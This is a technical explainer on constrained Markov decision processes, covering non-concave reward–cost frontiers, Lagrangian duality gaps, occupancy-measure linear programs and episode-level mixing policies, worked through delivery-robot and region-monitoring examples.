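# Non-convex reward–cost frontiers, duality gaps and mixing policies across episodes

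## Reward, cost budgets and the frontier between them

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions to maximize its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. The cost may be fuel, delay, money or expected harm. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) is an early treatment in which the agent maximizes long-run average reward under a hard limit on long-run average cost. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) lists later applications, including routing in telecommunication networks, hospital admissions and infrastructure maintenance.

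The reward–cost frontier of such a problem gives the highest expected reward attainable at each budget. Many practical methods handle the budget indirectly, by penalizing the agent for each unit of cost and adjusting the penalty until the cost meets the budget. Whether this works depends on how the frontier curves, which in turn depends on which policies the agent may use, and above all on whether it may choose at random.

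### States, policies and expected cost

At each step the agent observes a state s, which includes everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, and takes an action a. The state and action together determine the reward r(s, a), the cost c(s, a) and the probabilities of the next state. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each action. Under a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same action in the same state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

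The expected discounted reward and cost of a policy are

R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  and  C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the sums run over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later steps count for less; one can also read it as the probability that the episode goes on after each step. E stands for an average over everything left to chance, including the starting state, the transitions and any random draws by the agent. With Π for the set of permitted policies and b for the budget, the problem is

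maximize R(π) over π in Π, subject to C(π) ≤ b.

Much of the literature states the constraint as a minimum on a utility instead of a maximum on a cost. A cost is a utility with its sign reversed, so results carry over once the signs are changed.

The budget b limits average cost, so a single episode may cost more than b. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), which is about choosing which measurements to acquire before making a prediction, distinguishes a budget on expected cost from a hard budget that every run must respect. The best value under the hard budget is never higher than under the expected-cost budget, and the paper's duality statement covers only the expected-cost budget.

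### Three routes for a delivery robot

The running example is a delivery robot that must carry a parcel across a town by one of three routes. Each delivery is one episode, and always taking the same route is a deterministic policy. Cost is the expected harm to passers-by, on some agreed scale.

| Route | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0.5 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 10 |

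The budget is b = 0.5. (The third route is always "route C"; the letter C otherwise means cost.)

Route A has cost 0 and reward 4, route B has cost 0.5 and reward 6, and route C has cost 1 and reward 10. Going from A to B adds 2 units of reward for 0.5 units of cost, while going from B to C adds 4 for the same increase in cost. On a graph of reward against cost, B therefore lies below the straight line from A to C.

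The frontier is a function of the budget:

F(b) = the highest R(π) among policies in Π with C(π) ≤ b.

F never decreases as b grows, because a larger budget admits every policy that a smaller one did. If the robot must commit to one of the three routes, F is a step function that equals 4 for budgets from 0 up to 0.5, jumps to 6 at 0.5, and jumps to 10 at 1. At the stated budget, the best permitted route is B.

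The points on or below the frontier make up the attainable region. That region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The frontier is then a concave curve with diminishing returns, so each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. A "non-convex frontier" is one that is not concave, because "non-convex" describes the region underneath. The three routes on their own give a non-convex frontier, because the line from A to route C leaves the region.

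### Turning the budget into a price

A Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a price per unit of cost. The Lagrangian charges a policy that price for whatever it spends above the budget and credits it for whatever it leaves unspent:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b).

For a fixed λ, the term λb is the same for every policy, so maximizing L is an ordinary unconstrained decision problem in which each step earns r − λc, and standard algorithms apply. With λ = 2, routes A, B and C have total reward minus λ times total cost of 4, 5 and 8, so the robot takes route C and exceeds its budget. With λ = 10, the values are 4, 1 and 0, so it takes route A and uses none of its budget. The obvious next step is to try a λ between 2 and 10. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes the usual procedure, which is to improve the policy at the current λ and then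 adjust λ, which tends to rise while the policy violates the constraint and to fall otherwise.

Any price at all gives an upper bound on what the agent can earn within its budget. Write d(λ) for the largest value of L(π, λ) over the permitted policies. A policy that meets the budget has C(π) − b ≤ 0, so the Lagrangian adds something to its reward or leaves it unchanged, and d(λ) cannot be less than F(b). The dual value D(b) is the lowest of these bounds over all λ ≥ 0, and the duality gap is the distance that remains:

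duality gap = D(b) − F(b) ≥ 0.

Both terms depend on Π, since allowing more policies can raise F(b) and can also raise the bounds. The gap therefore depends on the class of policies as well as the problem.

Many results also need Slater's condition, which requires that some permitted policy keep its cost strictly below the budget. Route A is such a policy here. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the condition to keep the multiplier finite. When the duality gap is zero, the optimal multiplier is at most the difference between the optimal reward and such a policy's reward, divided by the amount of budget that policy leaves unused.

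### What the price is worth knowing for

Sometimes the weights on different objectives are known before anyone solves the problem. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine whose minerals sell at known prices per kilo, so that a weighted sum of the quantities is the revenue. Expected harm has no market price, though a designer can guess a weight for it. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, argue that tuning such weights by hand can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because no straightforward relation connects a weight to the resulting performance. They prefer to state the requirement as a constraint and compute the multiplier from it.

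The resulting multiplier can then inform the choice of budget. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the shadow price of linear programming, the amount by which the best attainable value would rise with one more unit of a scarce resource. In the present notation, λ is the slope of F at b where the frontier is smooth and the duality gap is zero. *CLAUSE* (2025), which studies a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph under limits on computation, interprets its multipliers as the accuracy gained per extra token or per extra step of interaction.

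A regulator could also use the optimal multiplier. Suppose a limit on expected harm binds an operator of delivery robots, and the multiplier is 3. Raising the limit by 0.01 would let the operator earn about 0.03 more per delivery. If the regulator values a unit of harm to the public at more than 3, it should not loosen the limit and has a case for tightening it.

That use has a practical motive, since the right budget is often unknown too. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) start from a provisional limit and ask the designer for a second function, the cost of relaxing it. Their method adjusts the limit until the marginal cost of relaxing it equals the marginal gain in reward, which is given by the multiplier. This comparison makes sense because the best reward is a concave function of the constraint level when all stochastic policies are permitted.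 At a corner of the frontier, there is a range of valid multipliers instead of a single slope.

On a staircase frontier, if the robot must commit to one route, raising its budget from 0.5 to 0.9 gains nothing, and reaching 1 gains 4 units at once. A regulator who used a multiplier to value a slightly looser limit would therefore be misled at almost every budget. The multiplier is a reliable guide to policy only when the frontier has the right shape, so the choice of Π matters in practice, though the formulas do not make this obvious.

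### Three kinds of randomization

Random choice is the standard way to change that shape, but the word covers different procedures.

A stationary randomized policy samples an action separately at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A robot that passes the same junction twice in one delivery may turn left the first time and right the second.

An episode mixture draws one policy at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. Chen and colleagues call this a mixing policy, and others use the terms mixture policy or mixed policy. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) describes sampling an index with the given probabilities, then running the policy with that index for the whole horizon. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each delivery, and takes route A on heads and route C on tails, has an expected cost of 0.5 before the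 toss. Once the coin has landed, the delivery's expected cost is either zero or twice the budget, depending on the route.

Switching on a fixed schedule involves no random choice by the agent. The robot might take route A on odd-numbered deliveries and route C on even-numbered ones, or change its rule at set times within a long run. Altman and Schwartz (1993), in *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov-Chains*, study such policies and show that the class contains an optimal one for long-run average costs. Other policies instead switch in response to results. The "steering" policies of Ma and Makowski, in *Steering Policies for Markov Decision Processes Under a Recurrence Condition*, alternate between two stationary policies to move the average cost observed so far towards a target.

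An example in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, adapted from work by White in 1982, quantifies the differences. It has one state and two quantities to maximize. At each step, one action yields 3 units of the first quantity and none of the second, and another does the reverse. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always taking the first action gives discounted totals of 30 and 0. Dividing the choice equally between the two actions gives the following.

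| Procedure | Expected totals | Totals in one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Draw an action at each step | 15 and 15 | Scattered around 15 and 15, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 |
| Draw a policy once per episode | 15 and 15 | Either 30 and 0, or 0 and 30 |
| Alternate, starting with the first action | 15.8 and 14.2 | Always 15.8 and 14.2 |

The schedule does not produce an even split only because discounting gives more weight to whichever action comes first. The two random procedures are exactly equivalent in expectation but differ greatly within any one episode.

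The agreement is general. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair of state and action,

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

and R(π) is the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. The same holds for C(π) with c in place of r. Two policies with equal occupancy measures therefore have equal expected reward and equal expected cost. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, show for finite problems that every stationary randomized policy has an episode mixture of deterministic policies with the same occupancy measure. They also point to a case in which no such mixture reproduces the probabilities of whole trajectories. A CMDP with an expected-cost budget treats the two procedures as interchangeable, even though a person exposed to the robot's failures might not.

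The difference is greatest when the run never ends. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) solves a long-run average problem optimally by drawing one deterministic policy at random at the first step and following it forever. The constraints hold on average over the draw, but the one run that takes place may violate them permanently.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero when Π contains every randomized policy and Slater's condition holds. Designers may have reasons to allow fewer policies. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* observes that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. A controller may also be able to represent only policies of a certain form. For each class of policies, we can then ask when a penalty on cost finds the best policy that meets the budget.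 Where it fails, the people who run the system and those it can harm also face the question of what they must accept to make it succeed, whether a random draw before each episode or a limit that holds only on average.

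## Why the duality gap is zero when every randomized policy is allowed

If an optimization problem has a concave objective and a convex feasible set, Slater's condition is enough to make the duality gap zero. A CMDP stated in terms of action probabilities does not meet these requirements, because the chance of reaching a later choice is a product of the probabilities of earlier ones, and such products are not concave. The proof that the gap is still zero changes the variables from the probability of each action to how often the agent takes it.

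### Averaging action probabilities

Suppose the delivery robot's trip has two junctions. At the first, the robot can take the ring road, which completes the delivery for a reward of 4 at no cost, or head for the market. The second is at the edge of the market, where the robot can cross the square for a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 1, or turn back and earn nothing. Crossing happens one step into the episode, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it adds 9 to the total reward and 0.9 to the total cost.

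Let p be the probability of heading for the market and q the probability of crossing once there. Then

R = 4(1 − p) + 9pq  and  C = 0.9pq.

A "bold" policy sets p = q = 1 and earns 9 at a cost of 0.9. A "cautious" policy sets p = q = 0 and earns 4 at zero cost. Averaging their action probabilities at each junction gives p = q = 1/2, which earns only 4.25, less than their average reward of 6.5. Reward is therefore not concave in the policy. The set of policies within a budget is not convex either. With a budget of 0.1, the policies (p = 1, q = 0) and (p = 0, q = 1) both have zero cost, but their average has a cost of 0.225. Ding and colleagues use their own example to prove that a single CMDP can have both a non-concave reward and a non-convex set of feasible policies.

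Tossing a fair coin before each episode to choose between the bold and cautious policies gives the midpoint, with reward 6.5 and cost 0.45. The cautious policy includes an instruction to turn back at the market, which it never reaches. Under the coin toss, every robot that arrives at the market is following the bold policy, so it crosses. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities instead gives the unused instruction equal weight, so half of the robots that reach the market turn back without earning a reward.

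### The linear program

Expected reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure ρ, as the formulas of the previous section show. It remains to describe which occupancy measures the agent can produce. Let μ(s) be the probability that an episode starts in state s, and let P(s | s′, a′) be the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The agent can be in s only because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere one step earlier. Hence, for every state s,

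Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′),

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′). These equations are the flow constraints. Adding them up over all states shows that the values of ρ sum to 1.

For a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, the whole problem is now

maximize Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a) / (1 − γ)

subject to the flow constraints, ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair, and Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ b.

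The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program. It has one unknown for each state-action pair, one flow constraint for each state, and one budget constraint. If two occupancy measures satisfy the flow constraints, so does any weighted average of them, so the set of attainable occupancy measures is convex. This set is a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces and finitely many corners. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses the same polytope to study a larger family of problems, whose objective can be any convex function of the occupancy measure.

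### From an occupancy measure back to a policy

A solution of the linear program is a list of frequencies, and the robot needs a rule for acting. The conversion is

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′),

with the sum taken over the actions a′ available in s. In words, the agent takes each action in proportion to its share of the visits to that state. In a state with no visits, any choice will do.

It is not obvious that the policy defined this way has ρ as its own occupancy measure. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on whether a single reward function can replace several objectives, gives a short proof. Let ρ(s) be the total frequency of visits to s. The conversion formula means that ρ(s′, a′) = ρ(s′) π(a′ | s′), and substituting this into the flow constraints gives

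ρ(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′) P^π(s | s′),

where P^π(s | s′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s in one step under π. This is a system of linear equations with as many unknowns as states, and it has exactly one solution because γ is less than 1. The visit frequencies that π really produces satisfy the same equations, so they must equal ρ(s).

The flow constraints hold for every policy, including those that depend on the whole history and those that start with a coin toss. The formula therefore turns any policy into a stationary randomized policy with the same expected reward and cost. In the market example, the coin toss gives frequencies of 0.05 for heading to the market, 0.05 for the ring road, 0.045 for crossing and 0 for turning back. The remaining 0.855 covers the time after the episode's work ends. The formula then gives p = 0.05/0.1 = 1/2 and q = 0.045/0.045 = 1.

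| Rule | p | q | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Bold policy | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Average of their action probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4.25 | 0.225 |
| Coin toss between them before each episode | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 6.5 | 0.45 |
| Stationary policy recovered from the coin toss | 1/2 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.45 |

The result of Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum mentioned earlier covers the opposite direction, that an episode mixture of deterministic policies can match the expected reward and cost of any stationary randomized policy. This holds because the polytope's corners correspond to deterministic policies, and every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. The weights are the probabilities with which the mixture picks each deterministic policy. Episode mixtures and stationary randomized policies therefore reach exactly the same pairs of expected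 reward and expected cost.

This equivalence holds only for a fixed set of transition probabilities and a fixed starting distribution, because ρ depends on both. The blog post gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the immediate step counts (γ = 0). Moving from left to right earns 1 unit of reward but subtracts 1 from a second quantity, whose average must not fall below zero. An episode that starts on the right adds 1 to both. If a fraction β of episodes start on the left, with β above one half, the best stationary policy stays on the left with probability (2β − 1)/β, which is one third when β = 0.6 and two thirds when β = 0.75. Unlike an ordinary decision problem, a CMDP may have no single policy that is best from every starting state.

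Reward and cost must also share a discount factor, because otherwise a single ρ does not determine both. The blog post cites a theorem Feinberg proved in 2000 for constraints with different discount factors. With m states and 2m − 1 such constraints, even checking whether the constraints can all be satisfied is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

### Concavity of the frontier

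Paternain and colleagues prove the zero-gap theorem (their Theorem 1) for bounded rewards and for states and actions that may vary continuously within closed, bounded sets. They work mainly with the "perturbation function", which gives the optimal reward as a function of the constraint levels. When the only constraint is on cost, this function is the frontier F. The proof that F is concave goes as follows.

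1. Take two budgets b₁ and b₂ that some policy can meet. Let π₁ and π₂ be optimal policies for them, with occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂.
2. For a weight w between 0 and 1, form the average ρ = wρ₁ + (1 − w)ρ₂. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some stationary policy π has ρ as its occupancy measure.
3. Cost is linear in ρ, so π costs at most wb₁ + (1 − w)b₂ and is permitted under that intermediate budget.
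4. Reward is linear in ρ too, so π earns exactly wF(b₁) + (1 − w)F(b₂). The best policy for the intermediate budget earns at least as much.

Therefore F(wb₁ + (1 − w)b₂) ≥ wF(b₁) + (1 − w)F(b₂), which is the definition of concavity.

If the designer counts episode mixtures as policies, concavity follows immediately, because a coin toss between π₁ and π₂ has the intermediate cost and reward. The occupancy measure is needed to show that a stationary randomized policy can achieve the same averages without the agent committing to one policy for a whole episode. In the three-route example, the frontier becomes the straight line from A to C, F(b) = 4 + 6b. At a budget of 0.5, the best attainable reward rises from 6, earned on route B, to 7.

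The rest of the argument is geometric. At any budget strictly inside its range, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ* be the slope of such a line at b. The slope is not negative, because F never decreases. No policy can earn more than the frontier allows at its own cost, so for every policy π

R(π) ≤ F(C(π)) ≤ F(b) + λ*(C(π) − b).

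Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ F(b). Since this holds for every π, the bound d(λ*) is at most F(b). The previous section showed that no such bound can be lower than F(b), so d(λ*) = F(b) and the duality gap is zero.

### Slater's condition and the size of the multiplier

Slater's condition places b strictly inside the range of feasible budgets. At the edge of that range, the touching line may have to be vertical. Suppose an agent chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and earns √x at a cost of x. With a budget of zero, it must choose x = 0 and earns nothing. A multiplier λ of at least 1/2 gives an upper bound of 1/(4λ) on the reward. This bound approaches zero as λ grows but is positive for every finite λ, so no finite multiplier is optimal.

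For a finite CMDP, the theory of linear programming guarantees a zero gap whenever some policy meets the budget, even if none meets it with slack. However, an algorithm can still increase the multiplier without limit. If the three-route robot has a budget of zero, for example, every multiplier from 6 upwards gives the correct bound of 4, so nothing in the problem stops the multiplier from growing.

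With slack, the limit on the multiplier given earlier follows in one line. Let π̄ be a policy that leaves an amount ξ = b − C(π̄) > 0 of the budget unspent. Because the gap is zero,

F(b) = d(λ*) ≥ L(π̄, λ*) = R(π̄) + λ*ξ,  so  λ* ≤ (F(b) − R(π̄)) / ξ.

For the robot with a budget of 0.5, route A has a reward of 4 and leaves 0.5 unused, so λ* ≤ (7 − 4)/0.5 = 6. The true multiplier is 6, so the bound is exact here, but it is usually looser. Ding and colleagues assume that each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and search for the multiplier between 0 and 2/((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is the slack. With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 0.1, the upper limit is 2,000.

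The factor of 2 in that formula lets us bound overspending. Concavity implies that a policy which exceeds the budget by x can gain at most λ*x in reward over the best policy within it. If each unit of overspending incurs a penalty of k, with k at least 2λ* and no credit for unspent budget, at least half of the penalty remains after any gain in reward. A policy whose reward minus penalty is within δ of F(b) therefore exceeds the budget by at most 2δ/k. This one-sided penalty depends on whether the expected total cost is above b, so a designer cannot split it into the fixed charges per step that ordinary algorithms need to train an agent on it directly.

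### What was known before 2019

Most of this theory is decades old. Derman and Veinott's *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972) gave an algorithm for minimizing long-run average cost under linear constraints on the frequencies of states and actions. Paternain and colleagues take the convexity of the set of occupancy measures from Borkar's *A convex analytic approach to Markov decision processes* (1988). Altman showed that, under suitable conditions, there is no duality gap between the linear program and its dual for countably many states and total expected cost, which includes discounted cost as a special case. Ding and colleagues call the proof of zero gap standard and cite both Altman's 1999 textbook and the 2019 paper for it.

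The 2019 paper brought the result to reinforcement learning, where practitioners were already adjusting multipliers during training without a guarantee that the bound they approached was tight. It also bounds the loss from representing the policy with a neural network or other approximator, and analyses an algorithm that alternates between solving the penalized problem and updating the multiplier. Ding and colleagues object that the analysis assumes a solver for the penalized problem, which is itself non-convex, and that the paper does not establish convergence to a global optimum.

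In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Paternain and colleagues, two reviewers addressed its novelty. One argued that Theorem 1 came close to assuming its conclusion. Slater's condition is usually applied to convex problems, where it already implies a zero gap, and the paper describes its problem as non-convex. This reviewer also asked which reward functions satisfy the condition and whether the result depends on the constraints being limits on expected totals. The second reviewer had found no other work on constrained reinforcement learning that mentioned the duality gap, and thought the paper had identified an issue that others had glossed over, though the algorithm seemed very close to existing ones.

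In reply, the authors clarified their assumptions, promised a fuller discussion of earlier methods, and added a numerical example. The first reviewer accepted that deriving a zero gap from the condition was not trivial, but still thought that assuming a feasible policy exists was strong, since designers can set the requirements however they like. Both sides were partly right. Slater's condition does not close the gap for a non-convex problem, so the concavity of F needs a proof, but that proof is short once the problem is written in occupancy measures.

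The mixing argument works for any limit on a convex function of the occupancy measure, because the average of two permitted measures is then also permitted. The proof does not extend to a limit on the cost of the worst episode, because that cost is not a function of the occupancy measure.

In the numerical example, an agent crosses a grid from left to right by one of two bridges. It receives 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step before that. The shortest path uses a bridge that the designers call unsafe, and the constraint requires the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. Solving the penalized problem exactly at each multiplier, with a shortest-path algorithm, made the gap effectively vanish. The gap shrank more slowly when a single approximate learning step replaced the exact solution. Both versions ended up on the safe bridge. A policy that used the full 1% allowance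 would still take the unsafe bridge about once in a hundred episodes, since that route is shorter.

### How few random choices are necessary

If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of equations and binding limits. The flow constraints alone give one equation per state, so a corner has at most as many positive frequencies as there are states. Every state the agent visits needs at least one action with positive frequency, so at a corner the agent takes exactly one action in each visited state. The corners of the flow polytope therefore correspond to deterministic policies.

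The budget on expected cost adds one constraint, so one more unknown can be positive and at most one state can have two actions in use. Some optimal policy is therefore deterministic except in at most one state, where it chooses at random between two actions. The policy recovered in the market example has this form, since it randomizes at the first junction and always crosses the square. An operator would only have to explain the robot's random behaviour at that junction to residents.

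The number of constraints limits how much randomization is needed. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves for long-run averages that K constraints require randomization in at most K states, provided that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. For discounted totals, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) shows that K constraints require at most K more actions than a deterministic policy uses, even with countably many states.

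Beutler and Ross reached a similar conclusion in 1985 for one constraint and long-run averages, using a multiplier λ. They solved the penalized problem at each λ and showed that the reward and cost of the resulting policy never rise as λ increases. The critical multiplier is the lowest λ at which the cost is within the limit. An optimal policy is then either deterministic or equivalent to choosing between two deterministic policies with a biased coin toss at every step.

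Such a coin toss averages action probabilities state by state, the same operation that failed at the market. It works when both policies choose an action that is best at the critical price in every state, including states they never visit. The cautious robot's policy doesn't meet this condition, because its instruction at the market is to turn back. With a budget of 0.45, the critical price is about 5.6, so crossing the square is worth about 4.4 after the penalty, while turning back is worth nothing. If the instruction were to cross, averaging would give the correct midpoint.

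### Equal values, but not necessarily a permitted policy

By Theorem 1, the dual value D(b) equals the best constrained reward F(b), so every optimal policy for the CMDP also maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*. But a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian need not be optimal for the CMDP. For the robot with a budget of 0.5 and λ* = 6, routes A and C both give a Lagrangian of 7, as does every mixture of them. An algorithm that maximizes reward minus 6 times cost could therefore return route C, which solves the penalized problem but costs twice the budget.

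Paternain and colleagues write that the constrained problem "can be solved exactly in the dual domain". This is right about the optimal value, but too strong if it means that solving the dual also gives an optimal policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that some deterministic policy always maximizes the Lagrangian, even when every optimal policy for the CMDP has to randomize. Zahavy and colleagues make the same point for their larger class of problems. A policy that maximizes the Lagrangian and uses exactly the budget b is optimal, but the multiplier alone is not enough to find one. In the robot example, the multiplier is 6 at every budget strictly between 0 and 1, while the share of deliveries the robot should send along route C rises from none to all as the budget increases.

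## A monitoring task in which the correct multiplier does not yield a policy

At the correct multiplier, the delivery robot is indifferent between two of its routes. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) constructed a small task in which the correct multipliers leave the agent indifferent between all policies. The duality gap is zero, so the multipliers give the exact optimal value but no information about how the agent should act.

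The agent monitors two regions, R1 and R2, and can travel between them only through a third, R0. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2 at the next step. From either of those, it can stay or return to R0. It aims to spend as much time as possible in R0 while spending at least one third of its time in each of R1 and R2. All shares of time are averages over an endless run.

Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be the shares of time spent in R0, R1 and R2. They add up to 1, so the two requirements leave at most one third for R0. An agent reaches this maximum if it chooses between its two available actions with equal probability at every step. Half of its visits to R0 lead to R1, and half of its visits to R1 are followed by another step in R1, so x₁ = x₀/2 + x₁/2 and therefore x₁ = x₀. Similarly, x₂ = x₀, so each share is one third.

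### The best policy at each pair of prices

There are two requirements, so there are two multipliers. Time away from a region is the cost here, which means that each multiplier works as a bonus for time spent in its region:

L = x₀ + λ₁(x₁ − 1/3) + λ₂(x₂ − 1/3).

Apart from a constant, the agent earns 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. Any long path is made up of four kinds of loop: staying in R1, which earns an average of λ₁ per step; staying in R2, which earns λ₂; alternating between R0 and R1, which earns (1 + λ₁)/2; and alternating between R0 and R2, which earns (1 + λ₂)/2. The best policy repeats the loop with the highest average. The table covers the cases where λ₁ ≥ λ₂, and the others follow by swapping R1 and R2.

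| Multipliers | Best policy | Share of R0 | Share of R1 | Share of R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | Alternate between R0 and R1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ < 1 | Return to R0 at every second step | 1/2 | Any part of the other 1/2 | The remainder |
| λ₂ < λ₁ = 1 | Anything that avoids R2 | At most 1/2 | At least 1/2 | 0 |
| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | Stay in R1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | Avoid R0 | 0 | Any part of the whole | The remainder |
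| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Any policy | Any | Any | Any |

In the first four rows, the agent breaks at least one requirement, including in the second row, where R1 and R2 together receive half of the time but need two thirds. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not discuss the case in the fifth row. An agent that starts in R0, tosses a coin to pick a region and stays there meets both requirements in expectation, but it never returns to R0, so its reward is 0 when 1/3 is attainable.

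At (1, 1), every step earns 1 wherever the agent is. The Lagrangian is therefore 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for every policy, which equals the best attainable reward. The multipliers also correctly measure the effect of tightening a constraint, since raising the required share of R1 by 0.01 takes 0.01 away from R0. But every policy maximizes the Lagrangian at (1, 1), so maximizing it does not identify the optimal ones. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observe that finding an optimal policy among the maximizers amounts to solving the original problem.

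All policies tie at the correct multiplier in this example because of its symmetry, but ties among some policies are common. As the previous section noted, some deterministic policy always maximizes the Lagrangian, so a tie is unavoidable whenever every optimal policy has to randomize. If only one policy maximizes the Lagrangian at the correct multiplier, that policy must be optimal, so the multiplier is enough to identify it.

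An agent can also solve the monitoring task without randomization. If it repeats the sequence R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, it spends exactly one third of its time in each region. It takes different actions on different visits to the same region, so it needs to remember where it is in the sequence.

### Updating the multipliers during deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose giving the agent this kind of memory by treating the multipliers as part of the state. The policy then chooses its action from the agent's location and the current values of λ₁ and λ₂. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of location and multipliers and learns to maximize the penalized reward for each. This is an ordinary learning problem, so any standard method works.

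During deployment the policy no longer changes, but the multipliers do. Time is divided into epochs of T₀ steps. At the end of each epoch, the agent updates each multiplier by

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η(r̄ᵢ − cᵢ)),

where cᵢ is the required average, r̄ᵢ is the average achieved during the epoch, and η is a step size. In the monitoring task, r̄ᵢ is the share of the epoch spent in region i and cᵢ is 1/3. A multiplier rises while its region receives too little time and falls while it receives too much. If it never reaches zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the accumulated shortfall. The floor at zero limits how far an agent can draw on past surpluses to excuse a later shortfall.

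Suppose the epochs are long enough for us to ignore the steps spent moving between regions. While both multipliers are below 1, the agent alternates between R0 and the region with the higher multiplier. The sum λ₁ + λ₂ then rises by η/6 per epoch, because the two regions together receive half of the time instead of two thirds. Once the higher multiplier passes 1, the agent stays in that region, and the sum falls by η/3 per epoch. For the sum to neither grow nor shrink in the long run, the agent must spend two thirds of the epochs alternating and one third staying in one region. The agent therefore spends 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of its time in R0, which is optimal, although no single epoch follows an optimal policy.

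Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this result. It assumes that some policy meets every requirement with slack, that each rᵢ differs from cᵢ by at most B at every step, and that an epoch's average is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. It then guarantees two things:

- With probability one, the long-run average of each rᵢ in the run that takes place is at least cᵢ.
- The expected long-run reward is at least the optimum minus ηB²/2.

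The first guarantee is stronger than the usual expected-cost constraint because it applies to a single run, not to an average over possible runs. It holds because the update rule accumulates shortfalls in the multiplier. If λᵢ starts at 0, the average shortfall after K epochs is at most the current value of λᵢ divided by ηK. The proof shows that the multipliers stay bounded under Slater's condition, so this limit on the average shortfall goes to zero as K grows.

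For the second guarantee, let g be the vector of differences r̄ᵢ − cᵢ in one epoch. The update implies

‖new λ‖² ≤ ‖λ‖² − 2η λ·g + η²‖g‖².

Adding this up over many epochs shows that, once the effect of the starting value has faded, λ·g is at most η‖g‖²/2 on average. In each epoch the agent maximizes the Lagrangian, whose maximum is never below the optimal constrained reward, so the expected reward plus λ·g is at least that optimum. Averaged over epochs, the expected reward therefore falls short of the optimum by at most the average of η‖g‖²/2.

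The stated loss bound of ηB²/2 needs a small correction when there are several requirements. The proof uses B to bound the length of the whole vector g, but the theorem assumes only that each component is at most B. With m requirements, the proven bound can be up to m times as large. In the monitoring task with η = 0.5, it is about 0.14 instead of 0.11. The actual loss is zero if the multipliers stay above zero, because both regions then receive exactly one third in the long run and R0 receives the rest.

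A smaller η tightens the reward bound but makes the agent slower to correct itself. To raise a multiplier from 0 to 1, the agent must accumulate a shortfall of 1/η epochs, which is 2 epochs at η = 0.5 and 100 at η = 0.01. Starting the multipliers at (1, 1) would avoid this delay, so knowing the correct multipliers is useful even though they do not determine a policy.

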